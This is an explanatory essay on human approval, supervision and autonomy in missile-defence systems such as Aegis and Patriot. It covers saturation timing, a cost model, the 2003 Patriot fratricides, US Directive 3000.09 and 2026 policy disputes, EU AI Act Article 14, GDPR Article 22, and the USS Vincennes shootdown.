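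The horizon formula doesn't apply to ballistic missiles, which descend from a great height. Commander Jeremy Robertson, who led the destroyer USS Carney through months of Houthi attacks, gave a figure for these missiles in Navy Times' *Inside the USS Carney’s harrowing and unprecedented deployment*: "From start to finish, it's anywhere from nine to 20 seconds." If the crew needed ten seconds to approve a shot, they would have time for two approvals at most and possibly none.

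Robertson also told reporters that the speed of these missiles meant he needed "100% confidence" in his tactical action officers, his watch teams and the ship's systems, according to Task & Purpose. A captain who trusts the tactical action officer to decide saves the time a report and a reply would take, often seconds, while a person still approves the shot. Removing layers of human approval is therefore worth doing before removing human approval entirely.

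### When several missiles arrive together

If one officer must approve every engagement and needs ten seconds for each, the officer can approve engagements against three missiles that appear together in the 36 seconds available against the slower missile. A fourth would bring the total to 40 seconds. The number of simultaneous targets the officer can handle is limited to the time available divided by the time per approval.

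A defence is saturated when targets arrive faster than it can handle them. The crew can be too slow to approve every shot needed even when the ship has plenty of missiles left and its radar has spare capacity. The spacing of an attack therefore matters as well as its size. An officer who would be overwhelmed by incoming missiles arriving close together could keep up with the same number arriving 15 seconds apart, for as long as the officer could concentrate.

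A second officer would double the capacity to six if the two could divide the targets between them. Under the U.S. Army's manual on air and missile defence (2020), crews also grow with the workload. When a battery (a unit of launchers and radars) fights independently, three soldiers can share the five fire-control functions, but medium to heavy loads require one soldier per function. According to the manual, a battery lacks the staff for this and may have to borrow some. Extra people also help little if every decision still has to go through one commander.

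An operator can also save time by approving a group of tracks together. Four tracks that appear to be missiles flying in formation then need one ten-second decision instead of four. But if they turn out to be friendly fighters returning home, one mistaken approval sends a missile at each of them.

Time pressure also removes checks after the first shot. With enough time, a U.S. Army crew can fire, check whether the target is gone, and fire again only if necessary. In a heavy attack, soldiers with weapons such as the shoulder-fired Stinger may shoot at one target and turn to the next without waiting to see whether they hit the first.

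When a Houthi missile came within a nautical mile of the USS Gravely, there was little evidence from combat about saturation attacks. An analyst quoted in Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) said it "remains to be seen" how well crews and systems would handle salvos if the Houthis coordinated more complex attacks.

### Comparing the costs

Even when a person has time to decide, a machine may be the better choice. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed choosing between them by expected value, the average outcome weighted by probability. Calculating it requires knowing how often failures occur, the rates at which the human and the machine miss real failures and raise false alarms, and the gains from right decisions and the losses from wrong ones.

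A simpler calculation of the same kind can compare the three control modes. It uses these quantities:

- p is the share of the system's proposed actions that are wrong.
- c is the chance that a person notices a wrong one.
- r is the chance that a veto arrives in time.
- f is the share of right actions lost because a person refuses or delays them.
- W is the cost of a wrong action (no longer the veto window).
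- M is the cost of missing a right one.

The starting point is a system that acts alone. Compared with that, requiring approval gains

pcW − (1 − p)fM

for each proposed action. The first term is the cost of the wrong actions that a person catches, and the second is the cost of the right actions that the system would have carried out if nobody had been involved. Supervision gains

pcrW − (1 − p)fM,

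with its own, smaller f. A supervisor who notices an error may be too late to stop it, hence the extra r. But right actions go ahead without waiting for anybody, so supervision loses fewer of them.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2% of proposed shots are wrong (p = 0.02), that a person notices half of the wrong ones (c = 0.5), and that a supervisor stops 40% of those noticed in time (r = 0.4). Each wrong shot does 100 units of harm (W = 100), each lost right shot does 10 (M = 10), and supervision loses 1% of right shots. Of 1,000 proposed shots, 20 are wrong. A person whose approval is required notices and refuses 10 of them, which prevents 1,000 units of harm. A supervisor notices the same 10 but stops only four in time, which prevents 400 units. The supervisor also loses an average of 9.8 of the 980 right shots, which does 98 units of harm, so supervision prevents a net 302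 units.

Each percentage point of correct shots lost because a human must approve them also adds 98 to the total loss. Approval is therefore better than supervision only if it loses less than about 7% of correct shots. Between 7% and 10%, approval is worse than supervision but better than leaving the computer alone, and above roughly 10% it is the worst of the three.

In a saturation attack, one more missile can push approval past these limits. If three missiles arrive and the officer has time to approve three shots, no shots need be lost to delay. If four arrive and he still has time for only three, a quarter of the shots are lost. Approval then causes 2,450 units of harm per 1,000 proposed shots and prevents 1,000. The captain can therefore have good reason to require approval for every shot against three missiles but let the computer fire without it against four.

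### How the surroundings change the error rate

The share of wrong proposals depends on both the system's software and the traffic around it. US Army crews took the Patriot missile system to Iraq in 2003 expecting heavy missile attacks, and set it to operate with considerable autonomy. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Pentagon advisory board's count of only nine ballistic missile attacks in the first 30 days, compared with 41,000 aircraft flights.

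Suppose a system mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 friendly flights, it makes about four false identifications. If it also correctly identifies nine missiles, nearly a third of its proposed targets are friendly. If it correctly identifies 900 missiles instead, fewer than one proposal in 200 is wrong, even though the software is the same. A captain cannot take p directly from a test report, because the test may have had a different mix of friends and enemies.

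In a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Hawley put the share of Patriot engagements in that war that hit friendly forces at 18%, nine times the 2% in the example. There were only two such incidents, so the percentage is an unreliable guide to future rates. If p is 0.18 and the other numbers stay the same, approval is better than supervision unless it prevents more than about two-thirds of correct shots.

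That result assumes that the person approving the shots still catches half of the errors. When a Patriot crew shot down a US Navy F/A-18, the system had identified the fighter as a ballistic missile and recommended firing. The operator approved the shot "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him", according to a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report quoted by Brookings, so having a human in the loop did not prevent the error. A high p is a reason to require approval only if the person has the time and information to find the errors.

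### Testing the assumptions

The model treats c as a fixed number, but people notice less when they are busy. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) analyses an imaginary air traffic control system that recommends where to fit an extra aircraft into the landing sequence. If a controller takes too long to understand a recommendation, its benefit disappears. After several such recommendations, the controller may start ignoring the system or accepting its suggestions without understanding them. On a ship, ignoring good recommendations raises f, and accepting bad ones lowers c. The example contains no measurements, so it supports the direction of these changes but not their size.

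A heavy workload in a large raid can therefore make human approval less effective, because some approvals come too late and the hurried officer catches fewer errors in the rest. A captain will overestimate c for the raid after measuring it in a quiet exercise, and may underestimate it for an ordinary patrol if all the measurements come from frantic drills.

The formulas also use averages, so they miss errors that occur together. A wrong-action rate of 2% could mean that one shot in fifty is wrong at random, or that the system performs perfectly in 49 equally large raids and misidentifies every target in the fiftieth because of a software fault. The expected cost is the same, but the second system could destroy a whole squadron in a minute. Supervision may work better in the second case than the formulas indicate, because a crew who see the first bad shot can stop the rest.

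People and machines may also make the same mistakes. In the other fatal Patriot incident of 2003, a British Tornado jet gave no working IFF response, and the crew mistook it for a missile that homes in on radar. According to Brookings, the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture that might have corrected them. Another soldier at the same screen would have added little because he would have seen the same faulty information. Connecting the battery to another radar might have raised c more.

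The largest uncertainty may be in W and M. The example makes a wrong shot ten times as costly as a missed one, which could suit a small drone near a busy air route but not a missile that can sink a ship with 300 people aboard. If M rises to 100, equal to W, supervision that loses 1% of right shots costs 980 units per 1,000 proposals and saves only 400. The computer should then act alone unless approval would lose less than about 1% of right shots.

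Some people object to weighing airliner passengers' deaths against those of a warship's crew. The passengers have not agreed to bear a risk to make the crew safer, and adding the two groups' deaths together hides this. A captain might instead choose the mode with the least harmful worst case, or rule out any mode that exposes civilians to more than a fixed risk. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss criteria other than expected value. The formulas can still show which estimates matter. If one mode is best under every plausible ratio of W to M, the captain can choose it without settling the ethical question.

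Designers can also change the consequences of an error. Larry Lewis, who wrote the Center for Naval Analyses report, recommends "tactical patience", in which an uncrewed vehicle moves closer to identify a possible threat instead of firing early in self-defence. If waiting turns out to be a mistake, the owner loses a machine but no crew. This lower risk reduces M and makes human approval easier to justify. The approach has obvious limits for a destroyer, where the same mistake could kill the people aboard.

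### Rules for changing mode

The U.S. Army manual, published 17 years after the Iraq incidents, sets the mode by type of target. Patriot crews may engage aircraft, drones and cruise missiles only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces. They may engage ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles (which home in on radar) in either mode, but typically use automatic mode because time is short. The operator can still override the automatic mode.

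Choosing the mode by target type fits the cost comparison well, since friendly aircraft are common and friendly ballistic missiles are not. However, the rule depends on a person or system first classifying the target correctly. In 2003 the Patriot system classified a Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and an F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, the two types that crews still usually engage automatically. The rule offers little protection against such errors. Adding conditions based on another source, such as a second radar or the planned routes of friendly aircraft, would be safer.

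The Army also changes who may decide to engage. When the air threat is light, that authority usually stays with a senior air defence commander. In a heavy attack, the commander may delegate authority over aircraft and cruise missiles in an area to a battery. A separate setting, weapons control status, limits what units may shoot at. Commanders usually set the strictest status, weapons hold, when the threat is low or many friendly aircraft are nearby. They can relax it when the threat is high or when they are certain that no friendly or neutral aircraft are present, and they can set different statuses for different threats at the same time.

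An Aegis captain could combine these ideas. In a hypothetical case, the captain might require approval for every engagement until a raid looks likely, then allow automatic fire only at low, fast tracks from one direction, provided that no friendly or civilian aircraft was in that sector. Approval would be compulsory again if a friendly aircraft entered the sector or the ship lost its IFF equipment. Permission for automatic fire would also lapse after 20 minutes unless the captain renewed it.

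Each part of that rule deals with a different danger. The captain has to act on the warning of a raid, because waiting for the fourth missile would use up some of the 36 seconds. The conditions for going back to human approval matter just as much. Patriot crews in 2003 had a reasonable plan for heavy missile attacks, but it was still in force when the sky was full of friendly aircraft. An expiry time makes someone reconsider the plan even if nobody has noticed that the situation has changed.

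The thresholds for entering and leaving a mode should differ. If a ship allowed automatic fire at four incoming tracks and required approval again at three, one track flickering on the radar could switch the mode back and forth and leave the crew unsure whether they or the computer controlled firing. Larwood and colleagues mention the standard engineering remedy, hysteresis, in which a system changes state at one value and back at another. The ship might allow automatic fire at four tracks and return to approval only at two or fewer. The crew would also need time to understand a situation the computer had been handling.

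### The argument from speed

Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) argue in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* that these choices will not last, because competition will gradually push people out of the loop. Each side tries to observe, decide and act faster than its opponent. If automation helps, commanders want more of it, and the person moves from making decisions to supervising, and then to being a "killswitch operator" who watches a system that never turns off. The opponent is under the same pressure and does the same, so neither side can slow down alone without falling behind. Feldman and colleagues consider this outcome inevitable unless a treaty prevents it.

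Evenly matched AI systems have been compared to two people fighting by hand. The fighters first size each other up, when they have some time to think, and then exchange blows by trained reflex, because stopping to think would be dangerous. As machines improve, people lose their role in the exchange of blows and eventually in the sizing-up.

The argument is persuasive for the last seconds of missile defence. A navy that required approval would have to intercept the 900 m/s missile closer to the ship, which gives an enemy a strong reason to build such missiles. But the argument includes no measurements of how quickly the pressure takes effect, and a few very fast decisions are weak evidence about nearly all decisions. In the same example, a drone flying at 50 metres a second leaves more than five minutes for judgment. Shooting it down 20 seconds sooner would seldom be worth a much higher risk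 of hitting a friendly aircraft.

A navy can also create slack, meaning more time than the decision needs. Moving the radar from the ship to an aircraft 900 metres up raises the time budget from below zero to almost two minutes, if the ship can fire using the aircraft's data. The U.S. Army likewise treats sensors as a way to give commanders time to decide, and regards destroying missiles before launch as the best defence. Similarly, a bank can hold a suspicious payment to give an analyst time to review it, and the hold is easy to reverse.

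Crews can do some of the thinking before the attack. Feldman and colleagues describe how a review board of officers and senior enlisted sailors on an Aegis ship studies the coming mission before each deployment and prepares packages of automated behaviour for the captain to activate. Work between attacks also helps. In *US destroyer commanding officer touts reach-back support for Aegis operations*, Fabey reports that Robertson credited specialists on shore with helping his sailors adapt their use of Aegis in the Red Sea. Both groups could influence what the ship did in nine seconds, even though neither could have approved a shot in that time.

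Planning ahead replaces a judgment about a particular track with a judgment about a type of track. The review board can consider a friendly fighter with a broken transponder if someone thinks of it, but cannot know when one will appear. Opponents can also reduce the time available to decide by jamming the radar aircraft, launching from closer in or sending more missiles at once. A captain who relies on the aircraft for two minutes to decide therefore needs a second set of rules, based on the ship's own radar, for when the aircraft is unavailable.

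## What laws and military policy require

Rules govern when an Aegis captain may let the computer fire. For American weapons, the main one is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The first version (2012) was the world's first policy on autonomous weapons, according to Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The department replaced it with a new version (2023). The directive is an internal order, not an Act of Congress, so the department can rewrite it.

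### The classes of weapon in Directive 3000.09

The directive sorts weapons mainly by who selects the target. A *semi-autonomous* weapon is intended to engage only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An *autonomous* weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An *operator-supervised autonomous* weapon is an autonomous weapon designed to let operators end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

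These classes match the control modes only roughly. Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, identify and rank possible targets and choose when to fire, as long as an operator controls which targets it engages. The class also includes homing missiles that lock on after launch, if crews use them so that the chosen target is probably the only one the missile will detect. Operators may be unable to stop such a missile in flight, so a semi-autonomous weapon can have a human in the loop for the launch and out of the loop afterward.

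Whether a weapon counts as supervised depends on how much damage is acceptable. A gun that fires 50 rounds before anyone can react might still qualify if those rounds do little harm. If a missile is heading for an airliner, even one hit is unacceptable, so the crew would have to be able to abort the missile in flight.

The glossary's examples of a specific target group include a particular flight of enemy aircraft and a particular formation of tanks. A general class of target, such as one model of tank, does not count. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, calls this the most significant clarification in the new text because it determines how much target selection a weapon can do before it counts as autonomous.

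### Human judgment and senior review

Every weapon in these classes must let its commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates.

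Pentagon policy also requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area that fit the intentions of its commander and operators. If it can't, it must stop or request more input. Its controls must show trained operators which actions they need to take and which the system will take. Scharre points out that the limit on area was new in 2023, and concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons without limits on time and area. He also notes that the standard for testing is softer. Testing once had to "ensure" that weapons work as expected, and now has to "provide sufficient confidence" that they do.

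Unless exempt, an autonomous weapon also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and from three again before the forces receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. Among other things, the officials check how the design and planned use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. At the second review, they also check whether engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially.

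The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 text listed three officials who could request a waiver, joining them with "and". The 2023 text uses "or", and Scharre observes that, in theory, any one of them can now ask alone. The 2012 text also excluded the legal review from the waiver. The new waiver clause lacks that exception, although a separate paragraph still requires legal reviews. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the United States to limit the use of waivers and make the reviews transparent.

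### Aegis and the exemption for defence

Operator-supervised weapons are exempt from the senior review if they engage "materiel targets for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". They must also be defending a staffed installation or a crewed platform, such as a ship.

Aegis needs this exemption because of Auto-Special, the mode in which the computer fires unless a person stops it. A separate exemption for semi-autonomous weapons covers only those with no autonomous mode, and Scharre describes Aegis as having modes of varying autonomy. The table compares the wording with Auto-Special on a crewed ship.

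| Wording | How Auto-Special compares |
|---|---|
| "Operator-supervised" | Fits if the crew can halt the engagement or abort the missile before unacceptable damage |
| "Materiel targets" | Fits, since missiles, drones and aircraft are all equipment |
| "Local defense" | Fits a missile approaching the ship; less clear for a distant target or the defence of a whole island |
| "Time-critical or saturation attacks" | Fits a supersonic missile or a large raid; a single slow drone is doubtful |
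| "Platforms with onboard personnel" | Fits a destroyer with its crew aboard |

The exemption therefore appears to cover the attacks that Aegis was built to stop, although the directive does not mention Aegis. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, indirectly supports this reading. He says the exemption covers the kind of systems that have protected bases and ships for decades, such as the Phalanx gun.

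Commanders must also ensure that nobody uses a weapon they already have outside the exempted uses without specific approval. An attack by a single slow drone is not a saturation attack, and it is hardly time-critical if the crew has minutes to decide. A captain who set Auto-Special to fire at single slow drones could therefore be outside the exemption, though the directive doesn't define "time-critical" in seconds.

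The word "materiel" rules out weapons that select people as targets, but it doesn't protect people inside a target. An aircraft is materiel even with a pilot or 200 passengers aboard, so protection for those passengers has to come from the rules on testing, identification and supervision.

Scharre points to another exemption, added in 2023, for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. It would let the Navy put a system such as Aegis on an uncrewed ship without senior review, and it is not limited to time-critical or saturation attacks. This is odd if the aim is to balance the harms of error, since the rule is looser for a ship with no one aboard to protect.

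### Why officials say a human is in the loop

The directive permits all three control modes. Weapons that wait for an operator to select the target need no senior review, nor do supervised weapons in the exempted defensive roles. An out-of-the-loop weapon that uses lethal force needs senior review or a waiver. Horowitz writes that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon and that the phrase "human in the loop" was intentionally left out of it.

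Officials' descriptions of the directive often differ from its text. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official claims that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive contradicts this by defining supervised autonomous weapons as able to select and engage targets without further operator input.

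Horowitz blames a confusion between two loops. In the operational loop, a commander authorises force and sends weapons on a mission. In the tactical loop, someone approves the individual target. He imagines a future air-to-air missile used where jamming has cut communications. A commander authorises the attack and an operator launches the missile, which then searches for a target by itself and cannot be recalled. Horowitz counts both the authorisation and the launch as human judgment over the use of force, but nobody can veto the target the missile selects, so target selection is out of the loop.

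Nuclear weapons are the exception. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which Horowitz quotes, commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

### New orders and disputes in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures American forces use to choose what to strike. The document is unclassified but not public. Bloomberg News reviewed it, and NDTV carries the report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current systems as "human in the loop" and future ones as "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. It adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous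 systems".

These passages come from a chapter on the future of targeting, so they are better evidence of the Pentagon's plans than of what commanders may do today. The document also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". That statement is hard to reconcile with Auto-Special unless the official did not count if-then rules as AI.

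Software that only recommends targets may not be covered by Directive 3000.09, which applies only to weapons. Mistakes in selecting targets can still be deadly. NOTUS reports that early in the 2026 war with Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school, reportedly because outdated data labelled it a military facility. The report does not establish that AI caused the error. However, human approval offers little protection when the information is wrong, as the Patriot incidents of 2003 showed.

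On June 5, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It ordered the secretary of war, the administration's title for the defense secretary, to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor its operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Corrective action can come after a mistake, so this definition does not require a person to approve each action or even have time to veto it.

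The deadline was September 3. News searches up to December 2, 2026 found no revised directive, so the 2023 text is the latest known version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued an update without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

The memorandum also bears on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Nguyen and Horowitz recount in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that Anthropic's contract barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon demanded use for "all lawful purposes", and when Anthropic refused to drop the limits, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans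 should make the final decision to use force.

Anthropic's limit was stricter than the directive, which allows such weapons after review. Anthropic's argument about reliability could weaken as the technology improves, but the argument for a human final decision would not. The government's argument is about authority. The memorandum makes commanders responsible for military AI and forbids arrangements that would let a company disable a system troops depend on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, but can grant temporary exceptions. Nguyen and Horowitz both look to Congress for firmer limits.

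The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would forbid the military from using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, or to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill would put the directive's phrase into law but, according to NOTUS, does not explain what that judgment would look like. It would also require the Pentagon to report to Congress on incidents involving autonomous weapons. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS described it.

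Another part of the bill would create a military command for robotic and autonomous systems. On September 30, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered preparations for a similar command, with a target date of October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

Oversight has not kept pace with these plans. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports findings by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. In February 2026, the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts for that work. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible AI strategy were incomplete. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons with AI to be consistent with that strategy.

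### The dispute over words

Horowitz would speak of human judgment and responsibility when discussing autonomous weapons, instead of humans "in", "on" or "out of the loop". He argues that the loop terms imply continuous human oversight of each engagement, which even existing conventional weapons don't have. For example, someone who launches a radar-guided missile does not supervise it all the way to the target. He also thinks that the supposed human-in-the-loop rule slows the adoption of useful weapons, because officers fear bureaucratic barriers that do not exist.

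He is right about slogans such as "always in the loop", but his alternative, "responsibility", loses information that crews need. A commander is responsible for a missile whether or not anyone can abort it. The loop terms distinguish these two cases if the speaker states the action they refer to.

A Just Security article proposes keeping the Pentagon's classes but tightening them. In one example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one, or who would be responsible if it hit something else. The article also suggests that "any armored vehicle" might be too broad to be a specific target group. The glossary already resolves that question by excluding general classes of targets, but it does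 not cover what happens when a chosen group breaks up.

Tighter definitions would also have to deal with weapons that, like the SGR-1 sentry, can do more than their users allow. The article's example is the Altius drone, which its maker markets as having an operator on the loop. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on each target.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons prefer the phrase *meaningful human control*. They generally mean that people should understand what a weapon is about to attack and be able to stop it. For example, a commander who approved a mission in the morning cannot know that a school bus will be beside the target in the afternoon. The US government has consistently opposed the phrase because, Horowitz says, it implies a level of supervision that many existing guided weapons do not meet. The phrase also has no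 agreed definition, so it could be interpreted as loosely as "appropriate levels of human judgment". The main practical difference is that "control" suggests someone can still act after launch, when human judgment may already have ended.

### The talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. The United Nations had hoped for a binding agreement by 2026. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that countries at a November conference in Geneva instead agreed to two more years of work on proposals, which may be binding or voluntary. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, but arms producers including the United States, Israel and Russia objected. Every member must agree to the convention's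 decisions, so a few countries can block the rest.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban the use of autonomous weapons against people and restrict their other uses to military objectives. Shooting down incoming missiles would comply with both rules, so a treaty along these lines could allow the main use of Aegis while prohibiting drones that autonomously target soldiers.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

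The EU's AI Act of 2024 has more detailed rules on human oversight, but it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The oversight rules, in Article 14, apply to "high-risk" civilian systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses whether people can repay a loan.

| Clause | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 14(1) | The design must let people oversee the system effectively while it is in use |
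| 14(2) | Oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse |
| 14(3) | Oversight must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and its context. The provider builds measures into the system, identifies measures for the user organisation to carry out, or does both |
| 14(4)(a) | Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, and to spot unexpected behaviour |
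| 14(4)(b) | They must be able to stay aware of automation bias |
| 14(4)(c) | They must be able to interpret the output correctly |
| 14(4)(d) | They must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output |
| 14(4)(e) | They must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt |
| 14(5) | For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it |

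The abilities listed in Article 14(4) apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room for argument. Article 14 clearly permits human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control. It may also permit a system to take a single action before anyone can intervene, if a person monitors the system as a whole and can reverse the result. For example, a recruiter can restore an application that software rejected overnight. The case for permitting such actions is much weaker when they are irreversible.

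Only Clause 14(5) requires a human in the loop, and it has an exception. The EU or a member state can decide by law that a second person's check would be disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum cases.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them until December 2, 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Even then, Article 14 will not cover the bank's software for blocking suspicious card payments, because the Act excludes fraud detection from its high-risk category for credit scoring.

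### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Closing a customer's account might also count, but declining one card payment may not be serious enough.

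There are three exceptions. An organisation can make such a decision automatically if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

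Article 22 therefore permits human-in-the-loop decisions freely and out-of-the-loop decisions under these exceptions, with access to human review afterwards. An organization cannot avoid the article by adding a person who approves everything. Under guidelines that EU data protection regulators adopted in 2018, the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

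Human-on-the-loop control can fit Article 14 better than Article 22. Suppose the bank's software will close an account in sixty seconds unless an analyst cancels, and the analyst never opens the case. If the system were high-risk, the analyst's power to stop the closure would count toward the human oversight that Article 14 requires. But no person considered the customer's case, so under Article 22 the bank would struggle to show that the decision was not solely automated.

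## Making a person's approval count

An approval works as a check only if the person giving it could refuse for a good reason. The bank's analyst needs evidence from more than just the system making the proposal, and enough time to weigh it. She also needs the authority to refuse, and refusing must not leave her worse off than approving would.

Any one of these can be missing while the others are in place. An analyst who sees only a fraud score has no other evidence to check it against. Telephoning the customer would give her independent evidence, but she can't make a five-minute call if the queue allows her one minute per case. If a manager must countersign her refusals but not her approvals, her authority to refuse is mostly nominal. And if the bank blames her for missed frauds but never counts the honest customers she has blocked, she will learn to favour blocking.

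### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On July 3, 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. People made every important decision. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, and his report, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988), compares the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes.

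The crew had reason to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners also used, and intelligence reports had warned of trouble around the July 4 holiday. An Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS Stark the year before. That morning, Iranian gunboats had fired on the Vincennes's helicopter, and the cruiser was shooting at the boats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late.

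The table gives local time and nautical miles.

| Time | What the ship's computers recorded | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | New track at 47 miles, sending a Mode III code | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, still only Mode III | A sailor reports a military code and a possible F-14 |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells its regional commander that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
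| 10:22 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Captain Will Rogers holds his fire |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, then 14 miles, 12,000 feet | A sailor starts to report that the aircraft is descending |
| 10:24 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | Rogers has turned the firing key, and the first missile leaves |
| 10:24 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The missile hits |

The mistake about the code came from a separate readout. Civilian and military aircraft both use Mode III of the IFF system, while only military aircraft use Mode II. The airliner sent Mode III code 6760 for the whole flight, but the sailor responsible for identification saw Mode II code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. His readout picked up replies from a set distance, which he had to adjust by hand as a track moved. Fogarty found that the sailor had left the setting near the airport for almost 90 seconds while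 the airliner flew on. Radio signals were travelling unusually far that day, so the readout could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The ship's main computer never attached a Mode II code to the airliner.

The error in the reported altitude is harder to explain. Reports to Rogers were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, a sailor who passed track information to the commanders, began calling out a falling altitude, although the tapes show a steady climb. Fogarty thought the coordinator might have read out the range, which was falling, and others took it for altitude, or that the coordinator might have confused the two numbers himself. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced that an attack is under way unconsciously distorts new information to fit that belief. Several sailors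 later remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed through 33 seconds after the missile hit it.

Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. For most of that time he was fighting the gunboats. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, and when the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, books and loose equipment fell to the floor of the combat information center. He kept his display on the boats and relied on his air-warfare adviser. When the aircraft was 20 miles away, the adviser wanted to fire, and Rogers refused once because the ship had detected no fighter radar. By the time it was ten miles away, he believed that waiting longer would put his ship within range of the aircraft's missiles.

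### Many approvals, one source

Others besides Rogers approved the shot. The regional commander agreed to it in advance, on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first. The sailor who pressed the firing button asked for the order again and got it. None of these approvals added a check on the altitude or the code. The commander had no live data link to the ship, so he had to rely on what the crew of the Vincennes told him. The adviser had the correct altitude on the console in front of him but did not look at it. He testified that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", meaning people he had worked with and trusted.

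Independent evidence existed on the frigate USS Sides, which was following the same aircraft from about 18 miles away. Two of her sailors thought it was a flight carrying pilgrims, and her captain judged it no threat to his ship. The published timeline shows no message passing either opinion to Rogers. On the Vincennes itself, an officer jumped up and called out that the track might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard, and the engagement continued. No procedure required anyone to stop and check when a member of the team disagreed.

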